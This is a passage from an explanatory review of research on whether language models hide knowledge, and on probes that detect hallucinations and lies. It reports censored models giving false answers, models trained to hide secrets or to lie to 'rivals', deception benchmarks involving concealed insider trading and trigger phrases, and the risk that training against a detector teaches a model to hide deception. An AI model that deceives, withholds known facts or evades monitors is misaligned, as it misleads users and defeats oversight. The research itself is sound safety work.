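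GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without reasoning first. Recall was worse for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages, but could directly recall only 63.3% of the ones it had encoded. Reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts that such models had missed, compared with at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues suggest that apparently hidden knowledge may be facts that a model can recall only in the right context.

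Failed recall accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors, compared with the one in ten calculated above for Llama. Model size probably explains part of the difference. As Google's Gemma 3 models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts they had neither encoded nor managed to work out fell from 85% to 23%. The definitions also contribute, because a model has to pass only one of two tests to have encoded a fact but all four questions to know it, so the method is bound to find some gap. There is no single figure for how often a model that answers wrongly has the right information, but the strongest models tested on Wikipedia facts usually seem to have it.

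### Secrets that researchers planted

None of these errors requires a motive. To study withheld knowledge, Cywiński and colleagues trained models to hide the user's gender or a secret word, and another to follow coded instructions without revealing them. They checked that the models had learned what they were meant to hide. The gender model, for example, had to choose between answers that depended on the user's gender, and did about as well as an ordinary model with the gender written in its prompt.

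A smaller model then played the auditor and tried to guess the secret from a conversation and the output of an elicitation method. The auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time for both gender and coded instructions when the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", or had the model write the user's next message. The auditor had five guesses at each coded instruction and one at the gender, where a blind guess would be right half the time. Almost nothing worked on the secret word when the model refused a direct question, because training had strongly suppressed that one English word, but asking for it in another language helped.

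Tools that read activations helped the auditor less. A model can refuse a question without representing the secret at that moment, which leaves nothing for such a tool to find. In an earlier draft of the work, these tools had seemed much better at finding the secret word, but this was a side effect of training the model only on conversations related to the secret, which biased its activations towards it. After the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat, the tools lost most of that advantage. Planting a secret lets researchers be certain of what a model knows, but it can also make the secret unrealistically easy to find.

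### Censorship as a natural test

Some companies have trained models to withhold facts for reasons unrelated to research. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models with downloadable weights in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference. When asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong or the treatment of Uyghurs, these models often refuse to answer or make false claims, but they occasionally answer correctly.

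From 960 candidate questions, the researchers selected 90 that Qwen3-32B tended to answer badly. They collected more than 1,500 relevant facts from GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, and counted how many appeared in the replies of two Qwen3 models. Over ten replies per question, the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, gave 26% of the facts by default and 73% after fine-tuning on general examples of honest behaviour. The examples didn't mention the censored subjects, so the additional facts must already have been in the model.

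Two methods that required no training also worked well. One put 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers before the real question. The other dropped the usual chat format and had the model continue a document in which a censored Chinese AI answers the question and an "Unbiased AI" then gives a better answer. Both worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, though no method eliminated false answers. But having the model write the user's next message, one of the best ways to expose planted secrets, made the Qwen3 models' answers less honest. Results from planted secrets were therefore only a partial guide to what would work on models that companies had trained for their own purposes.

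Withholding explains these results better than failed recall does. The false answers cluster on political subjects, and letting the models reason first made no significant difference to their honesty, whereas it recovered many of the facts in the experiment by Calderon and colleagues. Still, some of the successful methods may work by disrupting the censorship without making the model more inclined to be honest, since filling the prompt with ordinary chat and fine-tuning on a standard chat dataset also helped.

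Whether the models are lying is harder to settle. If a model believes whatever it consistently asserts in a neutral conversation, a censored model could count as believing the official line. An "Unbiased AI" might also be just a character whose views the model imitates. But Casademunt and colleagues also asked each model whether its own replies, presented as another model's, were accurate. The models identified false replies almost as well as uncensored GPT-4.1-mini did. A model that makes a claim and then marks it as false in a slightly different setting comes close to the ordinary idea of a liar.

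### Is a decodable fact a known fact?

When a censored model states a fact under a new prompt, the fact came from the model. A probe's output is weaker evidence of what the model knows, because the probe is also trained. It can learn to detect something that merely correlates with truth. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, a sufficiently complex probe can also fit noise. Even if a probe reads the right information, the model's later layers may never use it.

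Control tasks help researchers check whether a probe is fitting noise. In a version that John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, researchers give each word an arbitrary label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe does as well on the arbitrary labels as on the real ones, it has probably memorised its examples, and its accuracy shows little about the model.

Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this differently, by keeping the facts in the training questions separate from those in the test. Their probe could not have learned who made the Volvo B58 from its training, so its preference for "Volvo Buses" had to come from the model. They also trained it on questions that the model had answered correctly, with one right and one wrong answer to each. If the right answers had come from familiar questions and the wrong ones from unfamiliar questions, the probe could have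 learned to detect familiarity instead of correctness.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that existing detectors are much worse at catching errors that come from a model's associations with a subject. For example, a model may write that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it strongly associates him with the city. To find errors like this, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. In a Llama model, the detectors had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 on errors that depended little on the name, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on errors that depended heavily on it. The detectors mostly picked up whether the model was recalling something about the subject, which it does for both true and false associations.

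A related problem is that a probe that can only choose between "true" and "false" has to pick one even for statements about which the model has no information. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a probe with a third category for such statements.

To test whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes. Some directions pass this test, including the one studied in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), but others fail. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a probe on Minerva-7B distinguished true premises from false ones 77% of the time. Removing the probe's direction from the activations restored the true answer in none of 25 prompts where the model had suppressed it, while removing a direction associated with the false word restored it in 11. *The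 Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a probe that recovered the truth perfectly, although small changes to the activations along its direction had no effect in two of the experiments.

A failed intervention shows that the output doesn't depend much on that direction, but a probe can still read the information there, so it can count as latent knowledge. Saying that the model knows the answer and is hiding it is a stronger claim, because it implies that the model could use the information but something is stopping it. A developer who only wants to catch wrong answers can use a probe without proving that claim or identifying the cause of an error, as long as the probe keeps working on new questions.

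## Can signals inside a model reveal its mistakes?

A developer without an answer key needs a confidence signal to tell a model's wrong answers from its right ones. Some signals use only the model's text, while others use the probabilities or activations behind it. They all miss some errors, and they work much less well on a model's own mistakes than several impressive results suggest.

### How to measure confidence

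The simplest signal is the probability the model gave to its answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model writes the lighthouse's year as "18" with probability 0.9 and then "71" with probability 0.5, the answer has a probability of 0.45. Longer answers have more tokens and so get lower probabilities, even when each token is likely. Researchers often correct for this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them.

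A developer can also ask the model to give its confidence as a number, such as 80%. In a method called P(True), the developer shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability the model assigns to the reply "True" as the score.

Another approach is to ask the same question ten times and count how many answers agree. But "1871" and "It opened in 1871" mean the same thing, and a simple comparison of the text would count them as different. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) dealt with this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sample ten answers and use a language model to check whether each pair of answers implies one another. Answers that do go into the same group. If P(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c, rescaled so that all the groups add up to 1, then

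semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c).

If the token probabilities aren't available, P(c) can be the share of the ten answers in each group. For the lighthouse, this gives:

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All say 1871, in ten different wordings | 0 |
| Six say 1871, three say 1817, one says 1854 | 0.90 |
| Ten different years | 2.30 |
| All say 1817 | 0 |

Entropy calculated from exact wordings would be 2.30 for the first row, the same as the third. The method's main weakness, shown in the last row, is that it can't detect an error the model makes every time. It can also group answers incorrectly. For a question about the launch of BSkyB's digital service, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and wrongly reported uncertainty.

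Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a right answer above a wrong one. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, P(True) 0.698, entropy over exact wordings 0.691, and a simple probe on the activations 0.687.

Other comparisons rank the signals differently. *The First Token Knows* found that a score based only on an answer's first token did slightly better than agreement in meaning, which requires several answers. Stated confidence varies most:

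| Models | Stated confidence | Another signal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.554 | 0.805 (probe) |
| Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | 0.700 | 0.820 (first token) |
| DeepSeek | 0.956 | 0.920 (P(True)) |
| Sonnet | 0.937 | 0.959 (P(True)) |

The first row comes from *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), the second from *The First Token Knows* (2026), and the last two from *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026). Gemma gave its highest confidence rating to almost 98% of its answers, so the ratings could hardly separate correct answers from wrong ones. DeepSeek's high score depends on how it rated just nine wrong answers, because it answered about 91% of 99 trivia questions correctly.

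A model's stated confidence can be useless on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on 50 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The model got almost none of them right. It gave a usable confidence rating on only three, and those ratings averaged 92%.

### Flagging invented names as a model writes

A single score for a whole page of medical or legal text doesn't show a reader which citation is invented. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score every token as the model writes it, focusing on entities such as people, organisations, places, dates and citations.

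To get training examples, the researchers had models write long answers to thousands of questions about specialist topics, famous people, published research and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer and searched the web for evidence of them. An entity counted as hallucinated if Claude found that the evidence didn't support it or was insufficient.

These labels were useful but imperfect. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. The researchers also planted 904 errors in passages paraphrased from Wikipedia. Claude caught 81% of the errors but wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

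The researchers trained the main probes on about 25,000 labelled answers from five models. For each token, a linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations near the end of the network and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because the mistake may be in only one of them, such as the last digits of "born in 2002". A stronger version of the probe includes LoRA adapters, which are small trained additions to the model's layers. These can change what the model writes, so the researchers penalised such changes during training.

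For Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROCs were:

| Test | Perplexity | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

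Perplexity measures how unlikely the model found the tokens it wrote, and token entropy measures how widely it spread its probability over possible next tokens. Without training on HealthBench or MATH, the probes did as well on medical answers as on general ones, and they detected wrong mathematical solutions even though these contained no invented entities. The probes' advantage in mathematics was less consistent for a smaller Llama model, where semantic entropy scored 0.852 and the linear probe 0.845.

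Probes trained on long answers also worked well on short ones. But probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on long answers. This is inconvenient because short trivia questions are much cheaper to label.

Obeso and colleagues don't think their probes are reliable enough for practical use. On long text, the best probes caught about 70% of the hallucinated entities while wrongly flagging 10% of the genuine ones. If an answer mentions 100 entities and 20 of them are invented, such a probe would flag 14 of the invented entities and 8 of the real ones. When the researchers used probe scores to make models abstain, reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. The method can also miss false claims about real things, such as one that credits a real scientist with somebody else's discovery.

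### Whose knowledge does the probe read?

A probe attached to one model can also check text written by another. The developer runs the finished text through the first model, and the probe reads that model's activations. Obeso and colleagues found that checking another model's text this way usually lowered the AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04. *Grounding Probes* (2026) likewise used the activations of a separate observer model to detect claims that a source document didn't support.

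A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the model that wrote a false claim had any internal sign that the claim was false. The signal may come only from the model reading the text. Obeso and colleagues also found that probes did worse on text from larger models, which fits this explanation, because a larger model may state true facts that the smaller model reading them never learned. Whose knowledge the probe uses doesn't matter for catching mistakes, but it matters a great deal for finding out what the writing model knew.

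### Why near-perfect scores don't carry over

Some probes seem to have nearly solved hallucination detection. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000 for linear probes on three models and four datasets, while methods that sample several answers never exceeded 0.541.

The true and false answers in this experiment came from the datasets, not from the models being tested. The probe read the model's activations as it processed each answer, while the sampling methods were given only the prompt. If a question comes with one right and one wrong answer, a score based on the question alone is about the same for both, so an AUROC near 0.5 is almost guaranteed. Aiersilan points this out and adds that the probes had the further advantage of being trained and tested on the same dataset.

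Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of task in *HalluTracer*. Their method averages the scores of probes from every layer. On ready-made true and false statements in a dataset called TrueFalse, it had an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99. They then used it to predict whether a model's own answer to a question from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, would contain an error. Here it reached only 0.71 to 0.81. Aiersilan used TruthfulQA too, and two of the models overlap:

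| Model | Answers supplied by TruthfulQA (Aiersilan) | The model's own answers (Guo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.914 | 0.712 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.915 | 0.754 |

Part of this difference may come from timing, since Guo and colleagues took their readings before the model had written anything.

The wording of supplied answers may also reveal which ones are wrong. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared the words in right and wrong answers from HaluEval, one of the datasets Aiersilan used, and got an AUROC of 0.98 without looking inside a model. This doesn't prove that probes rely on wording, because the comparison used the reference answer, which a real detector wouldn't have. There is better evidence from one of their own probes, which fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions. This still only suggests a similar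 problem in Aiersilan's results, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu's original prompts contained both answers at once, while Aiersilan's showed one at a time.

A more basic reason is probably that a dataset's false answers include many that the model would never give, and those should be easy to spot. The model's own mistakes, however, are false answers to which it assigned a higher probability than the truth. Cheang and colleagues found that mistakes that come from strong associations look much like correct recall in the activations.

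Probes also have trouble with new kinds of questions. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained a new type of probe and a standard linear one on two datasets and tested them on a third. Both did poorly on the third, although the new probe usually beat the linear one on datasets it was trained on.

Activations can still carry useful information about a model's own errors. Obeso and colleagues' probes scored 0.87 or more on long answers that Llama-3.3-70B had written itself. A failure can also be specific to one probe. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that most methods did no better than guessing on RAGTruth, a set of answers based on supplied documents, while *Grounding Probes* reached 0.89 on it. Part of that score came from differences in error rates between models and tasks, but the average within tasks was still 0.86.

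### The discrimination gap

Yona and colleagues use the term "discrimination gap" for models' limited ability to separate their errors from their knowledge, and suspect that the gap may be permanent. Their case rests mainly on published AUROCs, mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They also cite probes that fail on new data and errors that models make with high confidence. Training can get models to confess to deliberate violations, but the same training hasn't got them to report hallucinations. Yona and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can't report an error it doesn't represent.

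In their simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting errors from 25% to 5% cost 52% of the right answers. The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model declines to answer, so the answers it does give are less reliable than the figure suggests:

| Policy, for 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 75 | 25 | 0 | 25% |
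| At most 5 wrong answers | 36 | 5 | 59 | 12% |
| At most 5% of given answers wrong | about 2 | about 0.1 | about 98 | 5% |

The last row isn't in the paper, but it follows from the distributions Yona and colleagues used. If the model gives only answers that score above a threshold τ, it keeps a share 1 − τ^1.8 of its right answers and (1 − τ)^1.3 of its wrong ones. At τ = 0.71, these shares are 46% and 20%, close to the second row. For 95% of the given answers to be correct, the threshold must be about 0.985, and the model then gives almost no answers.

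A real model with the same AUROC might do much better than the last row if it had a group of answers that were almost never wrong. AUROC averages over every pair of right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether such a group exists. Yona and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish the whole curve of right answers against errors, and to show that a new method keeps more right answers at the same error rate.

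The simulation shows how much is lost at a given level of discrimination, but it doesn't show that models can't discriminate better. Obeso and colleagues' LoRA probes already exceed the 0.70–0.85 range, with AUROCs of 0.90 on long factual answers and 0.91 on medical ones. They reached 0.98 on TriviaQA, though Yona and colleagues are more concerned with obscure facts than with popular trivia. The evidence that current models have a large gap, especially on obscure facts, is stronger than the evidence that the gap is permanent.

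### Faithful uncertainty

Yona and colleagues' alternative to withholding uncertain answers is to hedge them. A response has what they call faithful uncertainty if its wording matches the model's own confidence. To measure that confidence, they sample k more answers and count how many contradict the original answer A:

conf(A) = 1 − (number of contradicting answers)/k.

The decisiveness of a claim, dec(A), is an estimate of the probability a reader would assign to the claim being true, based only on its wording. The faithfulness of a response is 1 minus the average gap between dec(A) and conf(A) over all its claims.

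Suppose a model answers that the lighthouse opened in 1871, and four out of ten further answers give another year, so its confidence is 0.6. If it writes "The lighthouse opened in 1871", a reader might think this is 95% likely to be true, so the faithfulness is 1 − (0.95 − 0.6) = 0.65. If it writes "I think it was 1871, but I'm not certain", and the reader would think 1871 is 60% likely to be right, the faithfulness is 1.

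Current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a version of this measure that weights every level of confidence equally. A model whose wording had nothing to do with its confidence would score 0.5. Yona and colleagues think it is more achievable to match a model's wording to its confidence than to eliminate its errors, because the model already determines its confidence and doesn't have to identify which of its answers are correct.

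They consider three objections:

- **It takes effort away from making models more accurate.** They reply that the two goals are complementary. Developers already have strong reasons to add knowledge, and a more knowledgeable model will still be unsure of some things.
- **Users prefer confident answers.** They reply that a model can hedge a single date or line of code without cluttering the rest of its answer, and that they aren't asking for hedges in creative writing. This deals with the clutter, but a company whose customers choose the more confident chatbot still has a reason to remove the hedges.
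- **Models do represent the truth, and better probes will find it.** They support the search, but doubt that one representation of truth covers every obscure fact. They think models' existing confidence signals are already good enough to use.

Training a model to hedge well is harder than defining the goal. Training examples are fixed, while the model's knowledge changes as it learns. If an example teaches it to say "I don't know" about a fact it does know, it learns to express uncertainty it doesn't have. A model could also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name, instead of using its own uncertainty.

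Yona and colleagues call faithful uncertainty a form of honesty, which is reasonable for a model that is guessing. But their measure compares an answer with the model's other answers, not with its activations. A model that knows a lighthouse opened in 1871 but says 1817 every time, without hedging, would get a perfect score.

### Features as rewards

Developers can also use an internal signal to train the model. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire, did this with Gemma-3-12B in *Features as Rewards*. A large model with web search can check claims, but this is expensive when training needs a huge number of checks. Using probes to read the internal signal cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps. The researchers estimate that using Gemini 2.5 Pro instead would have cost about $344,000.

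Gemini still supplied the labels for training the probes. The system then worked in four stages:

1. **Find suspect claims.** One probe locates factual claims in the model's text, and a second estimates the chance that each is a hallucination.
2. **Ask the model to reconsider.** In a separate conversation, the model decides whether to keep, retract or correct a suspect claim, and writes its response.
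3. **Score the response.** A third probe judges retractions and a fourth judges corrections. The reward also depends on whether the response is readable and on topic, which the original Gemma model judges.
4. **Train the model.** Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded responses more likely.

After training, the model writes 32 possible responses to each suspect claim, and the probes help choose the best one. The system then inserts it into the text, and the model continues writing from there. Altogether, this reduced hallucinations by 58%. For every 100 hallucinations the original model would have produced:

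- 10 disappeared because the trained model made fewer of them in the first place
- 35 disappeared because the inserted responses made the model more careful in the rest of its text
- 13 disappeared because the responses corrected or retracted them
- 42 remained.

Most of the improvement therefore depends on running the probes while the model writes. The original model, with the same monitoring and inserted responses but no reinforcement learning, had a reduction similar to the trained model's 31% without inserted responses. So roughly half of the 58% reduction was possible without reinforcement learning.

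Without inserted responses, the trained model made about 63 checkable claims per answer, almost exactly as many as the original, so its 10% improvement didn't come from saying less. But Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the 58% may partly reflect mistakes that Gemini makes consistently. The researchers checked labels by hand to reduce this risk.

### Can the same signal train and monitor a model?

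During training, Prasad and colleagues passed the trained model's text through the original Gemma, whose parameters stayed fixed, and applied the reward probes to the original's activations. Changes to the trained model's own activations could therefore raise its reward only by changing what it wrote.

They took this precaution because training a model against an internal deception detector can teach it to hide its deception instead of being honest. *The Obfuscation Atlas* reports this risk, but also finds that some training settings do produce honest models.

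Prasad and colleagues found no sign of such a problem in their experiment. After training, the reward probes selected equally good responses whether they ran on the original model's activations or the trained model's. The researchers acknowledge that more training could change this. They also never used the two probes for finding suspect claims as part of the reward, so those probes remained a somewhat separate check.

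Once a signal has been used as a training reward, it is weaker evidence of a model's mistakes. Suppose a probe flags 50 claims in a sample of text before training and 20 after it. The model may be making fewer errors, or it may be making errors that the probe no longer detects. You can't tell which from the probe's scores, so someone has to check the claims. If real errors also fell from 50 to 20, the training worked and the probe may still be a useful monitor. If they fell only to 45, the probe is no longer a useful monitor.

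So one signal can do both jobs only while someone keeps checking it against other evidence. Keeping a second probe out of the reward helps, but that probe isn't fully independent if both were trained on the same labels. All four of Prasad and colleagues' probes were trained on Gemini's labels, so they could miss the same mistakes Gemini does.

Web searches and human checkers can supply fresh evidence about names, dates and citations. The owner of the SmartVault has no such way to check what her predictor knows about the diamond. If she trained the predictor against her only detector and the alarms stopped, she couldn't tell whether it had become honest, so she would do better to keep the detector out of training.

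## Can the same signals reveal lies?

An error detector can flag a wrong year for the Port Ansel lighthouse whatever caused the error, but a lie detector also needs evidence of what the model believes. Researchers look for that evidence with a probe on the model's activations, the same tool they use to find honest mistakes, but they train it on different examples.

### True statements and dishonest instructions

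Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built truth probes from lists of simple statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They ran each statement through LLaMA-2 models and recorded the activations at the final full stop. They chose that position because of a separate experiment, in which they asked a model to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false, then replaced some of its activations with those from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. Replacing the activations at the end of the statement moved the model's answer towards "TRUE".

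The simplest version of their probe is a difference between two averages,

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ is the average activation vector for true statements and μ⁻ the average for false ones. If the vectors had only two numbers and averaged (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones, θ would be (2, 0), and the probe would score new statements by their first number alone.

A probe trained only on statements like "Paris is in France" might learn which names go together instead of which statements are true. Marks and Tegmark therefore added negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gave France a higher probability than any other country, so the most likely ending makes such sentences false. Probes trained on statements and their opposites worked better on new subjects. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate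 on statements about Spanish translations.

They also added θ to the activations for false statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, this moved the answers 85% of the way to the model's answers for true statements. The direction from logistic regression, the usual way of training a linear probe, moved them only 33% of the way, although it classified statements about as well as θ. Since all the statements were simple and uncontroversial, these results don't show whether θ represents what is true or what is commonly believed.

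A text predictor might represent truth because true statements tend to appear near other true statements. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on text with this pattern. It first memorised individual facts and much later learned to separate true statements from false ones, which helped it predict what came next.

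Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the best-known deception probe in 2025. Their training examples differ in the instruction the model receives, while the statement stays the same. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*:

1. **Write two instructions.** One is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world". The other replaces "an honest" with "a deceptive".
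2. **Add the same statement to both.** The researchers insert the start of a fact, such as "The blue whale is the", as the model's reply.
3. **Leave out the last five tokens.** The probe never reaches the word that would make the statement true or false.
4. **Train on the rest.** Logistic regression learns to tell from each token's activations which instruction came first.

To check a new reply, the researchers average the scores of its tokens and flag the reply if the average is above a threshold. They set the threshold so that it flags 1% of replies to ordinary requests.

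| Probe | What separates the two groups of training examples | What else the probe might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Truth probe | Whether the statement is true | Whether it is likely or widely believed |
| Instruction-pair probe | Whether the prompt asks for honesty or deception | Whether the model is playing a part |
| Follow-up probe | Whether the model has just lied, read from its reply to "Did you lie?" | Whether the model had been told to lie |

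The instruction-pair probe reportedly caught 96% of the lies in a set of role-played scenarios while flagging 1% of ordinary replies. But in *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the released code set the threshold differently from the published description. When they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies.

### A benchmark of lies

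Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench in 2025 to test lie detectors on many kinds of lie. It contains 72,863 honest and dishonest responses written by Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and Gemma-3-27B. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) explains that belief again means what a model consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie.

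| Dataset | What the model does when it lies |
|---|---|
| Instructed deception | Follows an instruction to deceive about a fact |
| Convincing game | Follows an instruction to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human |
| Insider trading | Conceals insider trading |
| Harm-pressure choice | Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question when the context is harmful |
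| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Denies knowing the answer to such a question |
| Gender secret | Denies knowing the user's gender, after training to know it and hide it |
| Soft trigger | Answers wrongly when the prompt contains a certain kind of phrase, after training to do so |

The test of what a model believes depends on the dataset. For instructed deception, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right.

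On most of the datasets, instruction-pair probes did little better than chance at the standard threshold. An AI judge that read the transcripts did best overall, but it couldn't detect false denials of knowledge, because a transcript doesn't show whether the model knows the answer. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, repeated some of the tests on Mistral. They trained one probe on other data and another on half of the dataset being tested. Each pair of AUROCs below comes from readings a fifth and two-thirds of the way through the model:

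| Dataset | Probe trained on other data | Probe trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.76, 0.84 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Gender secret | 0.40, 0.56 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.75, 0.82 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.94, 0.95 |

The activations clearly differ between lies and honest replies, but how they differ varies by dataset. On the last dataset, the probe trained on other data consistently gave the lies higher honesty scores than the honest replies.

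Wording could explain part of this. Of Llama's 139 lies in that dataset, 125 deny knowledge, compared with 135 of its 2,000 honest answers. Al Zami and colleagues point out that treating every denial as a lie gives an AUROC of 0.916 without looking inside the model. A probe trained on this dataset could therefore score well by detecting denials, and a probe that associates modest replies with honesty would score very badly.

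Some labels may also be wrong. The harm-pressure questions come from an existing multiple-choice test, and Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key. In the harm-pressure choice set, the checker disagreed with the key for 13% of the Llama responses labeled honest and 34% of those labeled lies. The checker makes mistakes too, but if the key is wrong, a model that picks the right answer under pressure is labeled as lying.

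### An ally and a rival

*The Truth Was Never Gone* uses a game to show how a probe can appear to detect truth while tracking something else. The prompt states a secret, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the flag's value. The model should tell an ally the truth and tell a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter whose meaning changes each time, so a probe can't succeed just by learning which letter comes next.

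| User | True value | Answer the game prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose you train a probe to recover the true value, using only conversations with allies. In those conversations the true value always matches the prescribed answer, so you would train a probe for the prescribed answer on exactly the same labels. This is perfect aliasing, and adding more conversations with allies won't help you tell which of the two the probe has learned.

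With rivals, the label for the true value is always the opposite of the label for the prescribed answer, so a probe with an AUROC of a for one must have an AUROC of 1 − a for the other.

In the main experiment, training rewarded Gemma-2-9B for being honest with allies and lying to rivals, until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth when tested on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on labelled conversations with both scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the model still represented the truth in a form that a probe could read.

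Perfect aliasing doesn't always make a probe fail. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the flag's value, probes trained only on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969. But testing a probe on honest replies won't show whether it will fail. With one prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, two probes had perfect scores on allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals.

Likewise, the direct translator and the human simulator in the latent-knowledge problem are hard to tell apart because they agree on every scene that people can label. The solution in the game is to add conversations in which the model lies, which the researcher can label because he set the flag. The SmartVault's owner can't label the break-ins that fool her, and a company may have no labelled lies from a model it has never caught lying.

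The prompt states the flag's value, so the probe may also have gotten its perfect score by finding a copy of the prompt instead of something the model believes. The probe trained on both kinds of conversation also had about twice as many examples. In a harder version, the model had to work out the value by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on both allies and rivals was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, so it probably wasn't reading a copy. But no model lied reliably in that version, and all the answers in these games were a single token long.

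### Does a wizard lie?

von Klinski and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer HHI research institute, looked for similar problems in more natural text. They collected 8,916 responses from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Half are correct answers from the ordinary assistant. In the other half, the models play one of 15 characters who reject well-known facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

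They tested eight earlier probes. At first each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could separate true answers from false ones just by recognising the prompt. In a second test, they put both answers after the character's prompt. They also built three tests in which some other property points away from the truth:

- **Likelihood.** Examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes the false answer more likely than the true one.
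- **Persona belief.** A character privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, but nothing tells the model to express that belief.
- **Compliance.** The model must give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers are "(13)" and "[11]".

These are some of the AUROCs for Llama:

| Probe | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probe, adapted to chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
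| Instruction-pair probe | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Probe trained on DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

DolusChat contains 129,776 replies, with truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt paired together. This pairing kept the probe trained on it from relying on the prompt, but didn't stop it from treating obedience as truth. Every earlier probe scored below 0.4 on the compliance test, except one whose results on other tests were mostly reversed. Like the prescribed answer in the ally-and-rival game, compliance usually coincides with truth in ordinary conversations.

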